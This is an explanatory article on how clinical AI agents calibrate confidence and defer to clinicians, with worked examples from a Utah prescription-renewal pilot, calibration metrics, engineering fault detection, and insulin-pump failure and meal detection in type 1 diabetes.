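# Confidence Calibration and Deferral in Clinical AI Agents

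## What does it mean for a clinical AI agent's confidence to be calibrated?

A clinical AI agent is software that handles several steps of a patient's care, such as asking the patient questions, looking up records, and recommending or carrying out an action like renewing a prescription. Its confidence is the stated or computed probability that its answer or action is right. That confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Developers want calibrated confidence mainly so that they can let the agent act alone only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the agent asks for more information or defers, meaning it hands the decision to a clinician (some sources call this escalation).

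Utah has approved a pilot in which a patient running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, can request a renewal from an AI agent made by the health technology company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent checks the patient's identity, reads the drug and dose from a photograph of the bottle, and compares them with the dispensing history in Surescripts, a prescription network. It then asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy. If the information conflicts, or the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", a physician decides. The agreement doesn't give numerical values for those thresholds.

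Suppose the agent computes a 0.9 probability that renewal is right. It could send the prescription, ask the patient for a recent blood-pressure reading, or defer to the physician. The choice depends partly on how harmful a wrong renewal is compared with an unnecessary handover, and partly on how accurate the 0.9 is. If one in ten renewals with that probability turns out wrong, the error rate is what the developer planned for. If one in four does, the same threshold results in two and a half times as many errors. For now, an inflated probability would do limited harm in Utah, because a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request in the pilot's first phase, according to the office's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The plan is to remove that check in later phases.

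*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* criticizes the loose use of "agent" in biomedical writing for predictive models, rule-based alerts and chatbots alike. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* distinguishes a chatbot, which answers one turn at a time, from an agent, which keeps a goal through many rounds of acting and observing and revises its plan as it goes. Confidence that is sound at each step can still be wrong for the whole task. *AI agents in clinical practice* also stresses that earlier AI tools produced output for somebody to read, whereas agents turn their output into actions through other software. A physician who reads an overconfident suggestion can still disagree with it. But LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clinician's Veto* that when an agent prescribes alone, its confidence estimate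 is the only thing that determines whether a clinician sees the case.

Calibration also depends on how the evaluator defines a right answer. Doctronic plans to compare the agent's decisions with those of reviewing physicians. A calibrated confidence of 0.9 would then mean that the physician agrees nine times in ten, which is a different claim from nine patients in ten coming to no harm.

### Calibration and discrimination

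In symbols, confidence is calibrated when

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that the agent reports. In words: among the cases with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The condition concerns groups of cases that share a number, and it is easier to satisfy than it looks. Take an agent that is right in 72% of cases overall and reports 0.72 every time. Exactly 72% of its 0.72 answers are right, so its calibration is perfect, and yet, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out about constant predictors in general, the number carries no information about which answers are more likely to be correct. As a gate it is useless. With a threshold of 0.7 the agent acts on every patient, and with a threshold of 0.8 it defers every patient.

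This agent lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A value of 0.5, which the constant agent gets, is no better than chance.

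AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a well-calibrated agent halved every number it reported, its AUROC would stay the same, but it would no longer be calibrated. Neither discrimination nor calibration implies the other. A gate needs discrimination to pick out the doubtful cases, and calibration so that the developer knows how much risk a given threshold admits.

### Scoring a hundred diagnoses

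Suppose an agent makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right. Accuracy matches confidence in the 0.6 group, but it is only 0.8 in the 0.9 group, so the agent is overconfident there.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one figure. The evaluator sorts the n predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) gives the standard formula, where B_m is the m-th bin and |B_m| the number of cases in it:

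ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here that comes to 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06.

The error of six percentage points comes entirely from the confident answers, which are the ones an agent would act on alone. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.8, the agent acts on the 60 cases at 0.9 and makes twelve mistakes instead of the six the developer expected. ECE doesn't reveal this because it averages over all cases and ignores the direction of the error.

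The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each case and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score needs no bins. In the 0.9 group, each of the 48 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 12 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 10.2. In the 0.6 group, 24 right answers at 0.16 each and 16 wrong ones at 0.36 each add 9.6. Dividing the sum, 19.8, by the 100 cases gives a Brier score of 0.198.

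The Brier score gives an agent no incentive to overstate or understate its confidence. If the true chance of being right is q and the agent reports c, the expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which rearranges to (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when c = q, so the agent gets its lowest, and best, expected score only by reporting q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. ECE is not strictly proper, because an agent can get a perfect zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence for every patient.

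The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts, a result that Lin and colleagues credit to a 1973 paper by Murphy:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the weighted average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and despite its name, lower is better. In the example, it is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy of 0.72, and higher is better. In the example, it is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.72)² = 0.0096. The base-rate term, 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, depends only on how often the agent is right. The three terms combine to give 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198, as before.

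The table sets the agent beside two alternatives that make the same 100 diagnoses and differ only in the confidence they report.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 cases, 0.6 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 for the same 60, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for all 100 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

The constant agent has a better ECE than the original, but the original has a better Brier score because its resolution outweighs its miscalibration. The agent in the middle row is the best of the three, and it differs from the original only in reporting 0.8 instead of 0.9. Relabelling cannot improve the constant agent, which would need new information about the cases.

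Real models show this divergence too. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight language models on 400 invented episodes of healthcare work. In one family of episodes, a patient wants a routine refill. The reference action is to answer when the information is complete, ask when the dose is missing, and escalate when a late message reveals symptoms of excess thyroid hormone. When the prompt told the models to check for such problems, Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.10 and the smaller Qwen3-4B had 0.31, so the larger model's confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy. But the smaller model had the higher AUROC, 0.77 against 0.67. It made more mistakes, but its confidence better distinguished its mistakes from its correct actions. One author, rather than a panel of clinicians, chose the reference actions, so these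 figures are better for illustrating the distinction than for ranking the models for clinical use.

### Why the error depends on the bins

The 100 diagnoses had only two confidence values, so they were easy to group. A real agent may report 0.87, 0.88 and 0.91 with only a few cases at each, so the evaluator has to pool neighbouring values. The evaluator's choice of how wide a range to pool affects the measured calibration.

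Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. If 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 in the example were right instead of 24, the agent would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. With two bins, its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With all 100 cases in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so the ECE would be zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent calibration error.

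Narrow bins have the opposite fault when data are scarce, because they can make a calibrated agent look miscalibrated. If a bin holds five answers from a perfectly calibrated agent, all at 0.8 confidence, four right answers would give a gap of zero, but chance will often produce three or five, and either gives a gap of 0.2. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps don't cancel across bins. The average gap in a bin like this is about 0.13. With 500 answers in the bin, it drops to about 0.014.

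The best number of bins is therefore a compromise that depends on the sample size. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that minimised the bias grew with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the sampling bias fades when there are few bins relative to the number of cases, but the evaluator then has a good estimate only of the binned error, which is a weaker notion than the true error. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends publishing a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence bin by bin, alongside any ECE.

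Sample size limits what we can conclude from the example. If the agent's 0.9 answers were right 90% of the time, it would get 48 or fewer out of 60 correct in only about 1.5% of samples, so the overconfidence is probably real. The 0.6 group's calibration is less certain, because 24 right out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 45% to 75%. Medical test sets also often contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. Zheng and colleagues scored each model on 320 test episodes, but these were variations on 32 scenarios, so they rightly computed their statistical uncertainty from the 32. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two published ECEs means little unless the bins and samples are comparable.

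### Chance and missing knowledge

A calibrated confidence of 0.6 does not show why the agent is unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise that remains even when the model of the situation is right. For example, two patients of the same age with the same blood pressure and kidney function start lisinopril. One develops a dry cough and the other does not, and nothing their physician can ordinarily measure would have predicted which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. The same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on the Utah pilot lists what a dispensing record may leave out: a recent creatinine result (a blood test of kidney function), a blood pressure measured in a clinic, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a recent pregnancy. Each matters when deciding whether to renew lisinopril, which the kidneys clear and which can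 harm a foetus. Some of these gaps are easy to close. According to a remark quoted by Drug Topics (2026) in April, the pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, although the agent cannot.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Another blood test will not predict who will cough, so it is sensible to weigh the options and perhaps let the patient choose. If the creatinine result is missing, the agent should get it before weighing the options. The agent may also be ignorant because its developers trained it on too few people like this patient, and no test of the patient can fix that. LaRocco and colleagues use the word "epistemic" only for this last situation, in which the reasonable response is to defer.

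Clinicians appear to want this distinction. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, who preferred a summary of the competing options when a case was ambiguous in itself, and preferred the agent to abstain when it had seen too few similar cases. The researchers' reason for withholding a recommendation in the second situation is automation bias, clinicians' tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. The prescribers were responding to written scenarios, so the survey doesn't show how they would behave with a full queue of renewals.

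The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. Lin and colleagues classify the uncertainty from an ambiguous request as aleatoric, although one question to the patient might resolve it. For a clinical agent, the practical test is whether any available question, record or examination could change the decision.

A single confidence number cannot answer that. Imagine two equally credible models of a patient. If both put the chance that renewal is right at 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the models agree that the case is a toss-up. If one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but now most of the doubt is about which model to believe. Information theory makes this exact:

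total uncertainty = average uncertainty within the models + disagreement between them

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. The total in both cases is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the first case, all of it is aleatoric. In the second, 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic.

The calculation needs several models, but a deployed language model is a single set of weights. Lin and colleagues note that treating it as the only credible model makes the disagreement term zero by construction, so all its uncertainty counts as chance, even where it reflects missing knowledge. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as ensembles of separately fine-tuned copies. For the patient on lisinopril, a cruder check would catch part of the problem, since software can look for a recent creatinine result before it computes any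 probability.

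## How do engineers measure confidence when they diagnose a fault?

Engineers have been automating diagnosis since the early 1970s, first for aerospace systems and chemical plants and later for car engines, gas turbines and industrial robots. Their usual method is fault detection and isolation (FDI), which means detecting that a system has a fault and identifying the faulty part. The designers of a typical FDI system calculate how often it will give a false alarm and how often it will miss a fault of a given size. The system doesn't attach a probability to each diagnosis.

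*Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020) describes a simple fault check that is common in production cars. One sensor measures the air flowing into the engine. The software also estimates that flow from two other sensor readings, manifold pressure and engine speed. If the measured and estimated flows differ significantly, either one of the three sensors is wrong or air is leaking between the airflow sensor and the cylinders.

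Engineers call the difference between a measurement and a model's prediction a residual. An older way to detect faults is to install duplicate sensors. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, and with three, engineers can settle it by majority vote. But duplicates add cost and weight, and engineers can't duplicate the engine. *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) traces the idea of replacing duplicate hardware with a mathematical model to work by Beard at MIT in 1971. In the same year, Mehra and Peschon proposed statistical tests on the residuals of a Kalman filter, an algorithm that continually corrects a model's predictions using new measurements. When the system is healthy and the model is right, those residuals are pure noise around zero with a known spread, so engineers can calculate error rates in advance.

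### From a residual to an alarm

With an exact model and noiseless sensors, any nonzero residual would mean a fault. In practice residuals are never exactly zero, so the designer sets a threshold and the system raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds it.

Suppose the residual of a healthy system is normally distributed around zero, and the system takes one independent reading a minute. The designer sets the alarm threshold at 3 standard deviations in either direction. A healthy reading exceeds it with probability 0.0027, so 1,440 readings a day produce about 3.9 false alarms on average. If a fault shifts the residual by 4 standard deviations, each reading triggers an alarm unless noise pulls it back by more than one standard deviation, so the chance of detection is 84% per reading. Raising the threshold to 4 standard deviations reduces false alarms to about 0.09 a day, or one every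 11 days, but also reduces the chance of detecting the same fault to 50% per reading.

A detector has more chances to catch a fault that persists. Even at a threshold of 4, the probability of missing it five times in a row is 3%. The designer can also test the average of several readings. Averaging four independent readings halves the noise, so the same fault amounts to 8 standard deviations of the average. Both error rates fall, but detection takes a few minutes longer.

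The probability that a particular alarm is right depends on both error rates and on how common faults are. The last column of the table is based on one such fault every 100 days, with one correct alarm counted for each fault.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per day | Chance of detection per check | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 3 | 3.9 | 84% | 0.3% |
| Single reading, threshold 4 | 0.09 | 50% | 10% |
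| Average of four readings, threshold 4 | 0.02 | over 99.9% | 30% |

An operator who took the 84% in the first row as the chance that an alarm is right would be badly overconfident, because only about one alarm in 390 is right. If faults came every ten days instead of every hundred, the same detector's alarms under the second rule would be right about half the time. So an engineer can use the error rates alone to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable, but needs to know the frequency of faults as well to have calibrated confidence in a diagnosis.

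The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that a system is working properly. The book chapter *Chapter 4. FDI Approach* states that a residual below the threshold means either that the system is working properly or that it has a fault the test cannot detect. Statisticians use a power function to give the probability of an alarm for each size of fault. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, a shift of 2 standard deviations has only a 2.3% chance of being detected in each reading.

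### Finding the faulty part

A single residual can reveal that something is wrong, but the system needs several to work out which part is at fault. Nyberg and Frisk give an example with one actuator, the component that carries out a command, and two sensors. If the command is u, the sensors of a healthy system should read

y₁ = 2u and y₂ = 4u + 1

Each equation gives a residual. A third comes from combining the equations so that u disappears:

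r₁ = y₁ − 2u

r₂ = y₂ − 4u − 1

r₃ = 2y₁ − y₂ + 1

With a command of 3, healthy sensors read 6 and 13, and all three residuals are zero. If sensor 1 reads 7 instead of 6, then r₁ becomes 1 and r₃ becomes 2. The second residual stays at zero because its formula doesn't include sensor 1. If the sensors are fine but the actuator delivers 2.5 instead of 3, the readings are 5 and 11. Then r₁ is −1 and r₂ is −2, while r₃ stays at zero because it doesn't depend on the command. Each fault therefore has its own pattern, or signature:

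| Residual | Sensor 1 faulty | Sensor 2 faulty | Actuator faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | responds | zero | responds |
| r₂ | zero | responds | responds |
| r₃ | responds | responds | zero |

Noise makes isolating a fault harder than detecting it, because isolation may require several residuals to cross their thresholds. Suppose the two sensors have equal, independent noise, and a fault shifts sensor 1 by 4 standard deviations. If each residual's threshold is 3 of its own standard deviations, r₁ crosses its threshold on 84% of readings. The fault shifts r₃ twice as far, but r₃ combines the noise of both sensors and its standard deviation is 2.24 times as large, so it crosses its threshold on only 72% of readings.

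Sometimes, then, only one of the two will respond, and if it is r₃, no column of the table matches. Nyberg and Frisk therefore treat a response as evidence but draw no conclusion from a missing one unless the test is known to be powerful. A response from r₃ rules out the actuator and leaves both sensors as candidates. If r₁ then responds too, only sensor 1 fits both responses. The system reports all remaining candidates, so the operator can see when the evidence hasn't settled the question.

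*Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) reports a test of this approach on the actuator of a passenger aircraft's cabin-pressure valve. The actuator has two electric motors, one of them on standby, so the software must detect a faulty motor before switching to the other. The researchers computed four residuals from measurements of voltage, current, motor speed and position, and designed most of them to ignore one measured signal. They also estimated physical properties such as electrical resistance and friction. They then deliberately introduced five faults: higher resistance, higher friction, and offsets in the voltage, current and flap-position signals.

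The combined patterns separated all five faults, though higher resistance and a voltage offset differed in only one symptom. With eight symptoms and a set of diagnostic rules, the system eventually distinguished ten faults. If the voltage stays nearly constant, the residuals may show that there is a fault but not which one. Isermann suggests applying a brief test signal to get more information, much as a clinician would ask the patient another question.

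### Allowing for an imperfect model

The calculations so far assume that a healthy system's residual is centred on zero. If the model's prediction is off by one standard deviation, a threshold of 3 gives about 33 false alarms a day instead of 3.9. Robust FDI methods are designed to keep the residual sensitive to faults but insensitive to errors like this.

One approach is to cancel a disturbance that nobody can measure. Suppose that in the earlier example an unknown disturbance d adds the same amount to both sensor readings, so that y₁ = 2u + d and y₂ = 4u + 1 + d. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a new residual,

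r = y₂ − y₁ − 2u − 1

which stays at zero in a healthy system whatever the value of d. An unknown-input observer does this for a system that changes over time. It is a running model that corrects itself with each measurement, and the designer chooses the corrections so that the disturbance has no effect on the estimation error.

The designer needs to know how the disturbance enters the system, but not how large it is. The method also uses up measurements. In the example, only one residual remains, and it responds to all three faults, so the system can no longer distinguish them. A fault that shifted both sensors equally would cancel out along with the disturbance. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, states the general rule that if a linear system has more measurements than unknown disturbances, engineers can ordinarily detect every fault.

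Errors in the model are harder to cancel. Chen suggests approximating them as disturbances or allowing for them in the threshold. If the engineer knows only that the true multiplier in y₁ = 2u is between 1.9 and 2.1, the residual can be as large as 0.1 times the command even without a fault. At a command of 10 that is 1.0, so a fixed threshold has to be at least 1.0 to prevent false alarms. An adaptive threshold changes with the command and is only 0.3 when the command is 3. If sensor 1 reads 0.7 too high at a command of 3, the residual is between 0.4 and 1.0, depending on the model error. Ignoring sensor noise, the adaptive threshold always catches this fault, while the fixed one always misses it.

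Engineers can treat noise the same way if they know its maximum effect. If noise changes the residual by at most 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives no false alarms. A fault that shifts the residual by more than 1.0 will always trigger an alarm, because noise can cancel at most 0.5 of the shift. Smaller faults may go undetected. Varga calculates the smallest detectable fault from the ratio of the residual's fault response to its noise response, so that buyers know the detector's limits.

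Varga considers the theory essentially complete for linear systems with faults that add to a signal. Many real systems are nonlinear, and *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on these and on uncertain models. In one method, engineers record the mismatch between the model and a fault-free system, then design the residual to respond as little as possible to that mismatch while remaining sensitive to faults. A residual that is less affected by model error usually detects faults less well. The result also depends on how well the recorded data represent the mismatch in service. Other methods calculate every output that each possible fault could produce and exclude the faults that could not have produced the measurement, but this requires a lot of computation for large systems.

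### When the error rates are trustworthy

Engineers can trust a fault detector's calculated error rates when they have a model of normal behaviour, a list of possible faults, noise with a known distribution or known bounds, and a way to inject faults to test the detector.

The model has to cover all the conditions in which the system will operate, because an error in the model looks the same as a fault. Nyberg and Frisk say that building the model is probably the largest part of the work. Engineers can learn normal behaviour from data instead, but Sheikhi and colleagues note that the standard methods assume that the training data contain no faults and that the inputs varied enough to show how the system behaves.

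The list of faults comes from experts, experience and experiments. A fault missing from the list can produce a confident but wrong diagnosis. In the example with three residuals, suppose both sensors and the actuator work, but wear in the machine changes the first relationship from y₁ = 2u to y₁ = 1.5u. Then r₁ and r₃ respond and r₂ doesn't, which is the signature of a faulty sensor 1. The technician would replace a working sensor, even with better thresholds.

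Small mistakes about the noise have large effects on the false-alarm rate. If the true standard deviation is 20% higher than the designer thinks, a threshold of 3 gives 18 false alarms a day instead of 3.9. If the designer knows the standard deviation but nothing about the shape of the distribution, that threshold guarantees only that false alarms will average no more than 160 a day. Guaranteeing an average of 3.9 would take a threshold of about 19. The false-alarm bounds in Sheikhi and colleagues' survey therefore assume more about the noise, for example that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Repetition and averaging also bring their full benefit only if the readings are independent. If one miss makes the next reading likely to be a miss too, the probability of five misses in a row is much higher than 3%.

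Engineers can test these methods by deliberately injecting faults. If they introduce the same fault 100 times and the detector catches it 84 times, the true detection rate is probably between 76% and 90%. They can check the false-alarm rate by running a healthy system, but confirming a low rate takes a long time. For example, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09 a day would take about 33 days without a false alarm. Some faults are too dangerous to inject because they could wreck the machine. For these, Nyberg and Frisk suggest using simulation or data from earlier real faults, but the measured detection rate is then only as reliable as the simulation or the records.

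## Why does the engineering approach fall short with a patient's body?

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets glucose move from the blood into the body's cells. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends under the skin. The tube can come loose, leak or get blocked. The pump then keeps recording doses that never reach the blood, and glucose rises. If this continues long enough, the patient can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

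Infusion-set failures can be hard to detect with FDI, even though they are mechanical faults. Pumps can monitor the pressure in the line, but many failures don't trigger the pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016). When the alarm doesn't sound, the remaining evidence is the patient's glucose, which also depends on food, exercise, illness and many other factors.

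### Detecting a failed infusion set

In *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017) built a detector for these failures and tested it on patients' records, whereas most earlier studies had used simulations. The detector uses the pump's record of insulin delivered and readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn under the skin that typically reports every five minutes. It compares the last hour with the same patient's last 24 hours, rather than with a prediction of what their glucose should be, so that people whose glucose is usually high don't get constant alarms.

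While a patient's one-hour average glucose is above their 24-hour average, the glucose fault metric grows each minute by the difference. It resets to zero when the one-hour average drops below the 24-hour average. If the last hour averages 200 mg/dL and the last day 160, the metric grows by 40 every minute and would pass the threshold of 100 at the next reading.

The insulin fault metric compares the estimated insulin in the blood over the same two periods:

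insulin fault metric = (one-hour average ÷ 24-hour average) − 1

The estimate comes from the pump record and a fixed formula for absorption, in which the effect of a dose peaks after about 50 minutes. The threshold is 0.4, or 40% more insulin than usual. The alarm sounds only if both metrics exceed their thresholds and glucose is rising faster than a set rate. These conditions describe a patient whose glucose is high and rising despite extra insulin, as it would be if the insulin were leaking out.

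The researchers tuned the detector on the records of 20 patients, who used 62 infusion sets over 352.7 patient-days and had 23 failures. It detected 71.8% of the failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day, or about two a week. They then tested it with the same settings on patients from two other studies. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Data | Patient-days | Failures | Failures detected | False alarms per day | Median time to detection | Share of alarms that are right |
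|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 352.7 | 23 | 71.8% | 0.28 | 262 min | 14% |
| Teflon and steel sets | 275.7 | 15 | 73.3% | 0.27 | 210 min | 13% |
| Control group of a drug study | 106.9 | 10 | 71.4% | 0.28 | 280 min | 19% |

At 0.28 false alarms a day, the detector gave about 99 false alarms over the 352.7 days of training data. It gave only 16 or 17 true alarms (71.8% of 23 isn't a whole number), so about one alarm in seven was right. A calibrated confidence in an alarm would therefore be about 0.14, not 0.718.

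Even that figure depends on how often infusion sets fail. The training data had one failure every 15 days, but it also had 5.7 patient-days per set, nearly twice the three days usually recommended. If failures were half as common in ordinary use, only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. Nobody knows the true frequency well. The case report and review *Does the Type of Cannula Matter?* (2024) notes that there is no reliable count of adverse events involving insulin pumps.

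A false alarm can still be useful. The median glucose when one sounded was 292 mg/dL, far above the usual target range of 70 to 180, so the patient probably needed more insulin anyway. But the alarm can be wrong about the cause of the high glucose, which the patient needs to know to choose between replacing the infusion set and taking another dose.

### Which engineering conditions fail

An engineer who injects a fault knows exactly when it began, but the infusion sets in these studies failed on their own. A team of engineers and clinicians estimated the starting times afterwards, usually choosing the last low point in glucose before the failure was discovered. An alarm counted as correct if it sounded between that estimated start and when clinical staff identified the failure. The measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on the team's judgement, and it may also include some luck. The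 detected failures lasted 10.6 hours on average, and at 0.28 false alarms a day, an unrelated alarm would fall within a period that long about 12% of the time.

Clinical staff also ended some failures early, which gave the detector less time to catch them. The missed failures lasted only 4.9 hours on average. Howsmon and colleagues suspect that the detector would eventually have caught them, but testing this would have meant leaving patients in danger. In the study of Teflon and steel sets, three other methods had the same 73% sensitivity as the new detector, and one of them was just an alarm at 305 mg/dL.

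Meals caused most of the false alarms. Among patients who recorded their meals, 80.2% of false alarms came within two hours of one, and the median gap was 63 minutes. Someone who eats three meals a day spends only a quarter of the day in those two-hour periods. Howsmon and colleagues attributed the false alarms mainly to meals for which the patient took too little insulin. Insulin's slow action may also contribute, since even the rapid-acting kind takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect. An hour after a meal, glucose can be high and rising even though the pump has just delivered a large dose, and this pattern triggers the detector.

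The detector also relies on its formula for insulin absorption. In the drug study, some patients received hyaluronidase, an enzyme that makes insulin act sooner. In these patients, sensitivity fell to 44.4% and false alarms rose to 0.33 a day. The researchers recommend retraining the detector when absorption differs this much. Retraining would work for a known drug with a consistent effect, but absorption also varies between patients, and from day to day in the same patient, without anyone recording it.

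### Detecting meals that nobody announced

Because meals look so much like faults, researchers have built separate detectors for them. Their main purpose is to let a pump respond to a meal that the patient hasn't entered. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* (Ramkissoon, Herrero and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of glucose and insulin with one extra term for everything the model leaves out, including meals and exercise. When that term and the measured glucose rise together strongly enough, the software registers a meal. The researchers tested three settings on ten simulated adults, who each ate 42 meals in 14 days.

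| Setting | Meals detected | False alarms per person in 14 days | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 99% | 20 | 68% |
| Compromise | 94% | 4 | 91% |
| Few false alarms | 47% | 0.2 | 99% |

The compromise setting gives about as many false alarms a day as the infusion-set detector, but about nine in ten of its detections are right, compared with one in seven for the infusion-set detector. This is because people eat several times a day, while infusion sets fail only every couple of weeks. The compromise setting did less well in a longer simulation with a wider range of meals, detecting 82% of them.

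*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. The median sensitivity was 88%, the median precision (the share of detections that were right) was 93%, and detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. Many of the studies used simulated patients, and the reviewers warn that differences in data and definitions make the results hard to compare. The delay also matters, since in one study where detection took 40 minutes, patients' glucose was in the target range less often than when they announced their meals.

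Varga's rule calls for more measurements than unknown disturbances. A glucose monitor and a pump record provide only one measurement of the body, while meals, exercise and illness are at least three disturbances. One of the fastest detectors in the review succeeded by adding a new kind of measurement, the movements of the wearer's wrist, from which it recognised eating within seconds.

### One measurement, several explanations

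Suppose that one unit of insulin normally lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and that 10 grams of carbohydrate raise it by the same amount. Glucose is now 280 and the target is 120. The standard correction formula, as Tyler and Jacobs (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, give it, divides the excess by the effect of one unit and subtracts any insulin still active. If none is active, the dose is 160 ÷ 40 = 4 units. Some hours later glucose has fallen only to 200. At least three explanations fit:

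| Explanation | Calculation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the insulin leaked out | 280 − 2 × 40 = 200 | Replace the infusion set |
| The patient ate 20 g of carbohydrate without reporting it | 280 − 4 × 40 + 80 = 200 | Take the missing 2 units for the food |
| An illness halved the effect of insulin | 280 − 4 × 20 = 200 | Use larger doses until the patient recovers |

If the software wrongly concludes that illness is the cause, the formula gives another 4 units of insulin, because 80 ÷ 20 = 4. But if the cause was food, each unit still lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the 4 units would bring it down to 40 mg/dL. That is dangerously low, and nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body.

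The timing of the rise may help to distinguish food from a leak, although meals with the same amount of carbohydrate can act at different speeds. The leak and the illness are harder to separate. The fall in glucose is

fall = share delivered × effect per unit × dose

With a fall of 80 and a dose of 4, the first two factors must multiply to 20, but they could be 0.5 and 40 or 1 and 20. Repeating the dose only gives the same product again, so the two factors are not identifiable from these data. An injection with an insulin pen would distinguish between these possibilities, because it bypasses the infusion set.

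Published models of glucose have the same problem. *Achieving Occam's razor* (2024) discusses a model of people who still make insulin, in which the rate of insulin production cannot be distinguished from the body's sensitivity to insulin using glucose readings alone. In *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics*, Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues (2026) describe the widely used Hovorka model, which in their formulation has 15 parameters for each patient and one measured output. Their goal was a digital twin, a model of one particular patient that can predict the effects of treatment.

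One study used ten days of data from each of 192 adults. The researchers ranked the model's parameters by how strongly each affects predicted glucose, fitted only the most influential ones on seven of the days, and tested the model on the other three. They report that this reduced prediction error by 60%. The result is good evidence that personal models can improve predictions, but a good prediction doesn't show that the fitted values are the patient's real ones, since different combinations can produce the same glucose curve.

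Sometimes a simple measurement helps identify a model's parameters. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (2026) examines how their identifiability depends on whether the patient's body weight is known. A clinic can easily measure weight, but the dataset didn't include it. Another approach is to estimate the whole range of plausible parameter values. Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference*, trained a neural network on simulated patients to do this quickly. An agent could treat a wide range as a sign that the data don't determine the parameter values, as long as real patients resemble the simulated ones.

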